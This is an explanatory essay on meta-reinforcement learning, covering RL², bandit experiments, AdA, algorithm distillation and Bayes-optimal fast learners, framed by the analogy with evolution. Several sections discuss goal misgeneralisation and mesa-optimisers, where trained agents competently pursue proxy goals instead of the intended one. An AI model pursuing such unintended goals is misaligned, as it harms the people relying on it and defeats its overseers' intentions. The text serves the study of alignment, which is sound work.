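# Meta-reinforcement learning as a two-level model of evolution and lifetime learning

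## Learning on two timescales and the question about goals

Meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which one learning process produces another. A slow process adjusts a neural network over many related tasks until the network can learn a new task of the same kind quickly, with no further adjustment. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) describe these methods in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* as ones that "learn to reinforcement learn", and date most of the work to after 2016.

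Learning on two timescales also occurs in biology. Natural selection worked over many generations and produced animals that learn within a single life. Several AI researchers and psychologists take the comparison with meta-reinforcement learning seriously. Selection shaped human brains by favouring those whose owners left descendants, yet few people organise their lives around leaving as many as possible. A network that learns might likewise end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded.

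### Reinforcement learning and a pair of slot machines

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward, with nobody demonstrating the right answer. An agent finds itself in some state of its environment and takes an action; the environment gives back a new state and a number, the reward. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, uses a foraging bird as the agent, choosing which field to search for worms. The bird's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total reward it collects over some stretch of time, usually with later rewards counting for a little less:

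G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return. This is difficult because the bird has to divide its time between exploiting a field it knows was full of worms yesterday and exploring a field it has never visited, which might be better or might be bare.

The simplest version of this problem is a two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines with unknown odds. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained a small network on it. At the start of each lifetime (they call it an episode, others a trial), they drew two payout probabilities, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The network then had 100 pulls, each paying one coin or none, before a new pair of machines was drawn. Training lasted 20,000 lifetimes. A player who pulled at random would average 50 coins per lifetime. A player who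 knew the better machine from the start would average about 67, because the larger of two such random numbers has a mean of two thirds. A network that learns within a lifetime averages somewhere between those two figures, because it has to use some of its 100 pulls to find out which machine is better.

The network needs a memory to learn within one lifetime. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. As the network runs, its units take on temporary values called activations. In a recurrent network, the activations from one step feed into the next, so a coin won ten pulls ago can still affect the current choice. On every pull, the network of Wang and colleagues received the pull number, the machine it had just played, and the resulting reward, called the reward input. When the researchers removed the reward input and left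 everything else in place, the network played at chance.

In this set-up, the network's weights change slowly while its activations change quickly. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, the outer loop, alters the weights over the 20,000 lifetimes. Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and gave the network 300 new pairs of machines. It still learned which machine to favour using only its activations, which were reset to their starting values before each new pair. This frozen network is the fast learner. In *RL²*, a method of the same kind, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) similarly describe the weights as holding the fast learning algorithm and the activations as holding its current state on the task at hand.

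The outer loop needs something to increase, and here that is the total reward over a lifetime, averaged over the task distribution, meaning the range of tasks in training and the probability of each. For the slot machines, leaving out the discount γ:

J(θ) = E over pairs M [ E( r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₀ | θ, M ) ],

where θ stands for the weights and M for one pair of machines. Because the sum runs over the whole lifetime, a pull that probably loses a coin can still raise J if it reveals which machine is better. So the outer loop favours weights that make the network explore early on, though nobody programs exploration in.

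### The comparison with evolution

Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, call evolution the "slow" learning process behind the learning that animals do in life. On their account it shapes the brain's inductive biases, the assumptions that a learner brings to its data before the data arrive. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, makes the match explicit: the outer loop solves the problem that evolution addresses, and the learning inside each task corresponds to what an individual learns. Term by term, with fitness meaning an organism's genetic contribution to later generations, including through relatives, the proposal comes to this:

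| Meta-reinforcement learning | Biology |
|---|---|
| Outer loop | Evolution by natural selection |
| Weights | Genome |
| Lifetime (100 pulls on one pair of machines) | An organism's life |
| Changing activations within a lifetime | What the organism learns |
| Training objective (average coins per lifetime) | Fitness |

Griffiths argues that tuning a learner in advance makes sense only if the learner will have limited data, as animals do. People who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived long enough to use what they learned. The slot-machine player also has limited data, since it gets only 100 pulls. Botvinick and colleagues draw a conclusion that bears directly on goals, arguing that evolution selects for a learning algorithm that exploits the regularities of the environments in which brains evolved, rather than a truly general-purpose one. Such an algorithm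 is not guaranteed to work in other environments.

Learning over a lifetime, like evolution, could be the slow process. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) describes three nested levels. Evolution provides general structure, learning over a lifetime provides skills such as navigating cities, and the fastest level is learning to find a particular restaurant in a new city. A brain could therefore contain its own outer loop. In a classic experiment, monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After many pairs, they had learned to learn within their own lifetimes, and needed only one try to work out which object in a new pair hid the food.

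The comparison with evolution is uncomfortable on the question of fitness, because people often pursue other goals. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a slow outer signal, such as reproduction or bankruptcy, that trains a fast inner process which may be "misguided". Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. They suggest this is because such goals are often simpler than fitness or give feedback more often. Eating, for example, gives feedback several times a day. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, mention the decision not to have children as a possible case of humans doing badly by evolution's standard. They also warn that the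 parallel is an "evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive intense scrutiny.

### Objectives, proxies and learned optimisers

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from Hubinger and colleagues. The training objective, which they call the base objective, is the quantity that the outer loop increases. The behavioural objective is the goal that best predicts what the trained agent does, including on tasks unlike those in training. A proxy is something that correlates with the training objective during training but can stop correlating with it later. Sweetness, for example, was once a reliable sign of nourishment but no longer is.

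In a loose sense, everything has a behavioural objective. Even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but knowing this is not useful. Hubinger and colleagues therefore add a stricter notion, the learned optimiser or "mesa-optimiser", which is a trained model that itself searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on some objective represented inside it. Good results alone do not establish that a model is a mesa-optimiser, since a bottle cap keeps water in without searching for anything.

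Hubinger and colleagues cite the work of Duan and colleagues as part of the evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* called the bandit results "extremely basic RL theory", since an agent has to look at its observations to find out which arm pays and so will naturally explore first and exploit afterwards. The commenter is right that this behaviour by itself proves little about whether the network that plays the slot machines is searching. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a network in a T-shaped maze that learns in a sense but hardly searches, because its whole policy might be to count recent failures and switch sides after enough of them.

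We can ask the question about goals without settling this, since a failure-counter and a planner can both end up pursuing the wrong thing. But the difference may affect how firmly they pursue it. Hubinger and colleagues expect a learned optimiser to pursue its own objective more robustly when conditions change, because it computes its actions from that objective.

### Why behaviour in training cannot settle the matter

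Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors and one whose goal is to reach red things would earn the same reward in these mazes, so both would look perfectly trained. Telling them apart requires a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment of this sort with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran capably to the end. Random coin positions in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved matters. The same researchers supply a formula that shows why the test conditions have to differ. Treat each reward function R as a hypothesis about what the agent pursues, and let τ be a record of its behaviour. Then

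η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R).

The plausibility of R after watching the agent is proportional to its plausibility beforehand times the probability that an agent pursuing R would act that way. If two reward functions agree on everything possible in training, each training record is equally probable under both, so watching more training does not change their relative odds. The odds change only when the agent faces a situation where pursuing one reward function would lead to different actions than pursuing the other.

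Even a good test compares only the goals that someone thought of. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right, and it took further experiments to favour "move right". Concluding that an agent has a particular goal also doesn't imply that it has anything like desire. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs that task well in that setting, and the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals.

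CoinRun is limited as evidence about fast learners because its agents were feedforward networks with no memory from one step to the next, so they could not learn from missing a coin. A fast learner can detect a drop in its reward and try something else. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had this opportunity because its observations included its past reward. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next, typically by following an expert bot. They then paired it with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent should have followed for a sphere or two, detected the penalty, and started exploring. Instead, it kept following the anti-expert and accumulating penalties.

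This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new conditions. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, defines it using two rewards, the intended R and another, R′. The agent acts as an R′-maximiser would in both training and testing, but an R-maximiser would act the same way only in training. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must have the abilities the intended goal requires, which excludes plain incompetence. When they turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, and no goal explained its behaviour.

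The two kinds of failure need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using one model of how the world responds and another of what earns reward. Improving the model of the world should reduce incompetence, but if the reward model is skewed, it also makes the agent better at achieving the wrong outcome.

### Four possible outcomes

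If the tasks change, does the fast learner pursue the old training objective, the reward it now observes, or a proxy, or does it fail?

The slot machines can separate these answers with two additions. Suppose the network also sees the coins drop into a tray, and that in most training lifetimes a green lamp marks the better machine. Training rewards coins, and the reward input always matches the tray. After training, the experimenter freezes the weights and breaks the links. In each new lifetime separate random draws decide which machine drops more coins, which one sends the higher numbers into the reward input, and which one has the lamp. Over many lifetimes the choices would show one of these patterns:

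- The network settles on the machine that drops more coins, whatever the reward input reads. It is pursuing the old training objective.
- It settles on the machine with the higher readings, even as the tray stays empty. It is pursuing the reward it now observes.
- It settles on the machine with the green lamp, which is a proxy.
- Its choices follow none of these, because it pulls at random or sticks to one side. It has lost its competence.

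An agent's behavior can also fall between the intended goal and a pure proxy. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and dodge monsters, with shields for protection, in 25-step episodes where monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields it no longer needed, though it still ate some apples.

The tray is included because the reward input was the network's only evidence about payouts in the original experiment, so a network that pursued coins and a network that pursued high readings would have made identical choices. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a set of research proposals, includes a similar test, which trains an agent that observes its previous reward, alters the observed reward at test time, and measures how far the agent continues to optimise the original. The essay *What is inner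 alignment?* considers slot machines with no reward input. The network must then rely on its own learned estimate of reward, which may be wrong on unfamiliar observations. Such a network would be pursuing the old objective but optimising a proxy in practice, so those two outcomes are less distinct than they appear in the list.

Arguments that trained AI systems may acquire unintended goals depend on the proxy outcome being possible. Langosco and colleagues consider this outcome potentially more dangerous than a loss of competence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states. A fast learner that reliably followed the reward it observes would correct some of these errors on its own, but its behaviour would depend on whoever controls that reward.

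## How slow training produces a fast learner

The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that produces a second reinforcement-learning algorithm, which is why Duan and colleagues named their version RL².

### RL² step by step

Each task in RL² is a Markov decision process, the standard formal description of a reinforcement-learning problem. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The experimenter only needs to be able to draw tasks at random from the task distribution, and does not have to solve them or describe what they have in common.

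A lifetime starts with one such draw. The network then makes n attempts at the task, each from a fresh starting state, while the task itself stays the same. In a maze, for instance, the walls and the target stay put between attempts. (Duan and colleagues call an attempt an episode and the lifetime a trial.)

At every step the network receives the current state s, its own last action a, the reward r that followed, and a termination flag d, which is 1 if an attempt has just ended and 0 otherwise. A reinforcement-learning algorithm written by hand would use the same information. On the very first step there is no last action or reward, so the network gets placeholder values instead. With h for the activations and θ for the weights, each step consists of two operations:

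hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, dₜ₋₁; θ)

aₜ drawn from π(· | hₜ; θ)

The function f is a gated recurrent unit, a layer that computes at each step how much of its old activations to keep and how much to overwrite. The activations carry over from one attempt to the next, so anything the network finds out in its first attempt is available in its second. The program resets them only when it draws a new task. In outline:

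```
start with random weights θ
repeat many times:
    for each lifetime in a batch:
        draw a task M from the task distribution
        h ← starting activations
        a, r, d ← placeholder values
        for attempt = 1 to n:
            s ← a starting state of M
            repeat until the attempt ends:
                a, h ← network(s, a, r, d, h; θ)
                s, r, d ← response of M to a
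    change θ to raise the average total reward per lifetime
```

The last line needs a precise objective. Let ρ be the task distribution, τ the full record of one lifetime, and H the number of steps in all its attempts together. The outer loop increases

J(θ) is the discounted sum of rewards over H steps, averaged over tasks M drawn from ρ and trajectories τ drawn from p(τ | θ, M):

J(θ) = E over M ~ ρ [ E over τ ~ p(τ | θ, M) ( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} ) ]

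The sum continues across the boundaries between attempts. Without the discount, raising J is the same as lowering regret, the difference between the total reward the best policy for that task would have received and the total the network received, because the best policy's total does not depend on θ.

To raise J, the outer loop estimates which way to change the weights. The basic estimate is the average over lifetimes of

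Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) · (Gₜ − bₜ).

Here Gₜ is the reward from step t to the end of the lifetime, and bₜ is a prediction of that reward, which Duan and colleagues computed with a second recurrent network. If more reward follows an action than predicted, the update makes that action more probable when the activations are similar. Since Gₜ includes reward from later attempts, slow exploration of the maze in the first attempt gets credit for reaching the target quickly in the second. Their algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization, also limits how much a single update can change the network's behaviour.

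### One lifetime at the slot machines

Suppose the network has finished training and faces a new pair of machines, where the left one pays 30% of the time and the right one 70%. A lifetime might begin like this:

| Pull | Input from the last pull | Evidence held in the activations | Machine played | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | placeholders | none | left | 0 |
| 2 | left, 0 | left 0 of 1 | right | 1 |
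| 3 | right, 1 | left 0 of 1, right 1 of 1 | right | 1 |
| 4 | right, 1 | left 0 of 1, right 2 of 2 | right | 0 |
| 5 | right, 0 | left 0 of 1, right 2 of 3 | right | 1 |
| 6 | right, 1 | left 0 of 1, right 3 of 4 | left | 0 |
| 7 | left, 0 | left 0 of 2, right 3 of 4 | right | 1 |

On pulls 3, 4 and 6 the network receives the same input, a coin from the right-hand machine, and its weights are the same throughout. Yet it plays right twice and then tries left again. This is partly chance, because the network outputs a probability for each machine and the program draws from those probabilities. But the probabilities also change, and they can do so only because the activations have changed. The tallies in the table are shorthand. A real network of this kind stores its evidence as a pattern over a few dozen or a few hundred numbers, and that pattern need not look like a count.

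After pull 100, the activations reset to their starting values, which erases the evidence they held. If this had been a training lifetime, its rewards would have contributed a little to the next weight update. The weights would still have stayed fixed during the lifetime, because RL² updates them only after a whole batch.

Other kinds of meta-reinforcement learning do change weights within a task. They train a set of starting weights so that a few ordinary updates are enough to learn the task. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, fit both approaches into one scheme by separating knowledge common to all tasks from knowledge of the current one. In RL², that separation is only implicit because a single network holds both types of knowledge.

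### How well RL² learns

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on slot machines with 5, 10 or 50 arms and compared it with strategies that people had designed for such games. UCB1 plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which favours arms it has seldom tried. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each arm from the evidence so far and plays the highest. The Gittins index gives every arm a score, and playing the top-scoring arm is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no strategy has a higher expected return given the same prior and evidence, provided the game never ends and later coins count for less. Thompson sampling and the Gittins index both had the true distribution of payout rates to work from. These are some of the average totals over 1,000 sets of machines:

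| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 10 | 500 | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² scored slightly higher than the Gittins index. It could do so because the index is optimal only for endless games and because the researchers had to approximate it. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² did clearly worse, achieving about 88% of the index's improvement over random play.

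The network might have been unable to carry out a better strategy, or the outer loop might have failed to find the weights for one. Duan and colleagues tested this by training the same architecture with supervised learning to copy the moves of the Gittins player. The resulting network did as well as the Gittins player, so good weights existed and the slow reinforcement-learning algorithm had not found them. The discount factor used in training, γ = 0.99, may have contributed. Under it, a coin 100 pulls away counts for 37% of an immediate one and a coin 400 pulls away for less than 2%, so the coins that early exploration brought in late in a long game counted for little.

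A fast learner that falls short of its training objective may not have a competing goal, because the outer loop may have stopped at mediocre weights.

The next test used random Markov decision processes with 10 states and 5 actions, where each attempt lasted 10 steps. Over 10 attempts, RL² earned an average reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm and 100.1 for random play. Over 100 attempts, RL² earned 1,913.7, less than the 1,973.9 earned by the best hand-designed algorithm, an optimistic variant of Thompson sampling. Duan and colleagues suggest that ten attempts are too few to explore such a task fully, so exploiting early earns more reward. Training on lifetimes of that length can produce early exploitation, while an algorithm designed for the long run keeps exploring.

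In the last test, the network saw only images from inside a three-dimensional maze and had to find a target. It earned 1 point for reaching the target, lost 0.04 for each step, and lost a further 0.001 for hitting a wall. Training used small mazes and lifetimes of two attempts. In new mazes of the same size, the network reached the target more than 99% of the time, and its successful routes shortened from an average of 52.4 steps on the first attempt to 39.1 on the second. In mazes larger than any in training, they shortened from 180.1 to 151.8. When the researchers allowed five attempts in the small mazes, the routes did not get shorter after the second and averaged 43.9 steps on the fifth. The network sometimes searched on its second attempt as though it had never found the target. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly with their random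 starting weights.

### What it takes for a fast learner to appear

Wang and colleagues independently arrived at the same method in 2016. For slot-machine tasks, they used a smaller recurrent network with 48 long short-term memory units. They trained it with an actor-critic algorithm, in which one output gives action probabilities and another predicts future reward. On pairs of unrelated machines, the network beat Thompson sampling and UCB, but not the Gittins index. That result is an average over the best 5 of 100 training settings.

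They also proposed conditions under which a fast learner appears. The network must have a memory, it must be trained with reinforcement learning, and the training tasks must be related. They wrote that experiments meeting these conditions are "almost certain" to involve meta-learning, whether or not anyone intended it. In their conclusion, they added that the network's input must include its last action and reward.

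There is strong evidence that the network needs memory to learn quickly. Wang and colleagues point to an experiment in which a goal moved to a new place in a familiar maze at the start of each lifetime. A network with memory took about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits, while a feedforward network never got faster. The two-armed bandit experiment had already shown that the network also needs the reward as an input.

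When tasks are related, the outer loop can build what they share into the network's weights. One experiment used eleven arms, of which one paid 5 and nine paid 1. The remaining arm paid at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm paid 5. A first pull on this informative arm earned 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for any of the others. The trained network still pulled it once, then spent its other four pulls on the arm that paid 5. Thompson sampling, even with the true prior, tried candidate arms to find the valuable one. The informative arm was in the same position in every lifetime, so the outer loop could find weights that made the network start there. The network's first choice therefore did not come from general curiosity. Duan and colleagues had mostly used tasks with little structure to exploit, and Wang and colleagues regarded the two papers as complementary for that reason.

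The conditions make a fast learner possible, but the outer loop may not find one in a given training run, so "almost certain" is too strong a forecast. Wang and colleagues built a version of the monkey experiment with unfamiliar images in place of the objects. Successful networks chose correctly from the second trial on, but with the best settings only 43% of runs of a two-layer network reached that level, and 26% with a single layer.

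Reinforcement learning is the most doubtful item on the list. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues used supervised learning in the outer loop to train recurrent networks that could learn new tasks with their weights held constant. The networks received the correct answer to the previous example as an input and became fast supervised learners. A network's inputs may therefore do as much as the outer algorithm to determine what kind of learner it becomes, and later work using imitation supports this.

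### Larger agents that still train on lifetime reward

The best-known descendant of RL² is the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) introduced in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. AdA replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer can directly access many stored moments of its past, whereas a recurrent network has to compress them into one running state. When the team compared networks of equal size, a plain recurrent network barely adapted, but giving it direct access to past moments closed most of the gap with the transformer.

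The single-player version behind the main results had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task has a goal and a set of rules, some of them hidden. A rule might make two objects vanish when they come near each other and put new ones in their place, so the agent has to experiment to learn which combinations are useful and which are dead ends. A lifetime consisted of one to six attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each. The agent received its previous reward as an input, and its memory lasted from one attempt to the next, as in RL². (The team calls an attempt a trial and the lifetime an episode, the reverse of Duan and colleagues.)

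On more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution, AdA's score on its last attempt rose with the number of attempts it was given. It was still improving at 13 attempts, more than twice as many as in its longest training lifetime, whereas the RL² maze network stopped improving after the two attempts it was trained on. On 30 tasks that people designed by hand, AdA's median score rose about as quickly as that of human players, although some players reported lag in the controls. People solved a few tasks that AdA failed to solve, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that hardly ever arises in XLand.

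AdA's outer loop still increases reward, but the formula for J does not fully describe it. A curriculum keeps choosing tasks on which the agent seems to have the most left to gain, judging by its last attempt. The task distribution therefore shifts as the agent improves, and no fixed average over tasks describes what the training favoured. Without the curriculum, adaptation was much weaker. For the first four billion steps, the agent also learned to match the action probabilities of a smaller teacher, which had trained from scratch by reinforcement learning.

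Since 2025, researchers have also applied lifetime reward to language models. Before this training, the models already have some ability to learn from their context, the text in front of them, because they have learned to predict enormous amounts of writing. The outer loop therefore strengthens an existing fast learner. Hoppmann and Scholz warn that without precise measures it is hard to tell how far such abilities amount to genuine meta-learning.

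Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, used the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and gave it up to three attempts at each task, stopping at the first success. After a failure the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, which stayed in its context for the next attempt. Later attempts carried a discount of 0.6, so a success on the third attempt counted for 0.36 of a success on the first, leaving aside a further discount within each attempt. The comparison was with the best ordinary method they tried, which trained on single attempts and used the same number of them per update. The percentages of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts were:

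| Task | Training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | single attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | lifetimes | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | single attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | lifetimes | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop, simulated shopping | single attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | lifetimes | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, lifetime training made the first attempt worse and the later ones much better. J allows this trade-off, since the information from a failed attempt can make up for the failure. Lifetime training also raised success on two kinds of household chore absent from training, from 58.1% to 81.0% on one and from 36.0% to 50.2% on the other. Training took about twice as long, because the attempts in a lifetime have to run one after another.

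ORBIT, a training method introduced in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses the RL² objective even more plainly. It rewards a language model for the number of successes in three attempts, without stopping after the first success or prompting the model to reflect. Training used five games, including Wordle, Blackjack and Minesweeper, and testing used two others, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. An eight-billion-parameter model's third-attempt success rate in the maze was 22% before training, 45% after ordinary single-attempt training on the same five games, and 55% after ORBIT. In Mastermind, ordinary training lowered the rate from 27% to 21%, while ORBIT raised it to 59%. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with ORBIT matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one of the leading models at the time, on the average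 of the two games.

Lin and colleagues credit the gains partly to better exploration. After failing once in the maze, the ORBIT model visited 4.69 new positions on its second attempt, compared with 4.11 for the ordinarily trained model and 1.64 for the untrained one. Most of the increase over the untrained model came with ordinary training, so exploration seems to explain only part of the ORBIT model's gains. The model probably also made better use of what it had seen.

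### Fast learners trained by imitation

When Duan and colleagues had a network copy the Gittins player, they produced a fast learner whose outer loop never tried to increase reward. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, turned the same idea into a general method. They ran a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saved its entire history, from its first clumsy actions to its last skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from everything that came before it, by minimising

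L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P( aₜ | history up to t, current observation; θ ),

where n runs over the tasks and t over the steps. Because the actions in these histories get better over time, a good prediction of the next action has to include the next bit of improvement. After training, the experimenters froze the weights and let the transformer act on a new task, with its own actions and rewards filling its context. It improved by trial and error, as the original algorithm had.

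Two comparisons support this explanation. A transformer trained only on the records of experts, which contain no improvement, mostly failed to learn new tasks. The transformer trained on records of improvement learned near-optimally only when its context was long enough to hold two to four attempts, since a shorter context contains too little of the improvement.

In a dark room with an invisible goal, the method matched RL², and in a water maze seen through a camera it came within 13%. It also learned new tasks from less experience than the algorithm it had copied. One way to achieve this was to keep only every tenth attempt from the histories, so that the transformer learned to improve in bigger steps. The two methods differed on a 10-armed bandit whose good arms were usually the odd-numbered ones in training and the even-numbered ones in the test. The transformer trained to imitate UCB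 did almost as well as UCB itself, but RL² did not. This is probably because RL² had learned where the good arms usually were, as its objective encouraged, while the imitator had copied a procedure that made no such assumption.

For the question about goals, the difference in outer loops matters more than the scores. During training, the RL² objective is the discounted sum of the rewards the fast learner observes. Algorithm distillation instead trains a transformer to predict accurately, and reward appears only in the history it predicts from. The transformer still collects reward because it imitates an algorithm that did. A system can therefore behave like a reward-seeker even if no outer loop ever selected it for earning reward.

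*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) applies imitation to a much wider range of tasks. It describes a transformer with 928 million parameters, trained on 710 million recorded steps from 209 tasks, including robot control, driving, and the heating and cooling of buildings. The transformer learned to predict what a skilled demonstrator would do in each situation, using a shuffled sample of other steps from the same task, with their rewards, as context. This method, called the Decision Pretrained Transformer, copies good actions rather than how an algorithm improves. The model learns fast because it has to work out from the context which task it is in.

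The researchers held back 46 tasks for testing and scored performance on a scale where random play gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 100. With up to 2,500 steps of demonstration in its context, Vintix II scored 102 on the new driving tasks, 92 and 78 on two sets of building- and energy-control tasks, and 100 on a set of control problems. It did about as well with an empty context in eight of the ten domains. High scores can overstate how much the model learns within a lifetime. On some of the training tasks, it was near the demonstrator's level from the first attempt, so it had little left to learn.

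Vintix II did worse without demonstrations on two sets of new robot-manipulation tasks, and Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are still weak at exploring. This fits their training, since a demonstrator who already knows the task has no reason to explore it. The researchers did not compare Vintix II directly with methods trained on lifetime reward. They left out RL² and its descendants because those methods interact with their tasks during training, while Vintix II learns from a fixed set of records. Vintix II also cannot move to an entirely new domain, because each format of observations and actions needs its own trained input and output layers.

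## What the trained network computes

In the smaller slot-machine games, RL² did about as well as the Gittins index, although nobody had given the network any probability theory. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. Average lifetime reward is highest when the fast learner plays Bayes-optimally, with the distribution of training tasks as its prior.

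### Why the ideal fast learner is Bayes-optimal

Prediction is the easier case. Suppose each lifetime has a single slot machine that pays out on 20%, 50% or 80% of pulls, with each rate equally likely. In 3,000 training lifetimes, the first pull will pay about 200 times on the 20% machines, 500 times on the 50% machines and 800 times on the 80% machines, or 1,500 times in all. The second pull will also pay in about 930 of those 1,500 lifetimes (40 + 250 + 640). After a first pull that pays, the network's best prediction is therefore a 62% chance that the second will pay too.

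Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. One coin changes the probabilities of the three kinds from 1/3 each to 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, and the average payout with those weights is 62%. The network never has to do this calculation, because the lifetimes that begin with a coin already contain the three kinds of machine in these proportions, and fitting a prediction to them is enough. Ortega and colleagues say that training therefore turns a hard problem of probabilistic inference into curve fitting.

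The same reasoning covers a network that chooses actions. Let e stand for the evidence, meaning everything the network has done and observed so far in a lifetime. Its activations start from the same values every time, so two lifetimes with the same e leave it with identical activations. It then has to use the same action probabilities in both, even if the machines are different. Among the training lifetimes that reach e, the share that comes from task M is

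P(M | e) = ρ(M) · P(e | M) / Σ ρ(M′) · P(e | M′).

Here ρ is the task distribution, P(e | M) is the probability of those results on task M given those actions, and the sum runs over all tasks M′. This is Bayes' rule with ρ as the prior. The network's action probabilities also affect how often e occurs, but they cancel out of the fraction because the network selects actions from the evidence alone, without access to M.

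The training objective J averages reward over all these lifetimes. It reaches its maximum only if, at every e that comes up, the network takes the action with the highest value of

Q(e, a) = Σ P(M | e) · E( reward for a, plus all later reward | M, e, a ),

where the sum runs over tasks M and the later reward assumes equally good choices from then on. Choosing this way at every step is Bayes-optimal play. If training discounts later rewards, the same argument applies to the discounted total.

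Hoppmann and Scholz use the example of a racing driver to illustrate how such play lowers performance at first. A driver who doesn't know how slippery the track is drives and brakes a few times to find out, and so finishes the first race more slowly.

A real network can fall short of the ideal described by the derivation. It reaches that ideal only if some setting of its weights allows optimal play and the outer loop finds that setting, which it failed to do for RL² with 50 arms and 500 pulls. J also doesn't depend on how the network responds to evidence that never occurs in training. That response depends on how the network happens to generalise, and Ortega and colleagues give lifetimes longer than those in training as an example.

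The prior is the mixture of tasks the network sees in training, so a curriculum such as AdA's changes the prior during training. Maximising an average ignores how widely the results vary, but Ortega and colleagues suggest that adjusting the mixture to the learner's performance could make the learner sensitive to risk.

### Keeping count

A Bayes-optimal player doesn't need to remember everything. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the evidence that serves just as well as the full evidence for deciding what to do next. For a slot machine whose payout rate could be anything between 0 and 1 with equal probability, two numbers are sufficient, the s pulls that paid and the f pulls that did not. The probability that the next pull pays is then

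(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

This gives 1/2 before any pulls, 2/3 after one coin, and 1/3 after one blank. The order makes no difference, so two coins and one blank always give 3/5. With two machines and 20 pulls, there are more than a trillion possible histories but only 1,771 combinations of the four counts.

One can draw this bookkeeping as a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them and for what to output in each. Every count is a state, and every pull moves the player to a neighbouring one. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 long short-term memory units to predict tosses of biased coins, in lifetimes of ten tosses. When they plotted the network's activations along the two directions of greatest variation, the points formed almost the same lattice as the counts of heads and tails.

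Training does not force a network to be this economical, though. A network that stored "coin, blank, coin" separately from "blank, coin, coin" would earn just as much reward if it acted the same way after both. Ortega and colleagues note that training runs with different random starting weights can end in different state machines.

### When an unknown machine is worth a try

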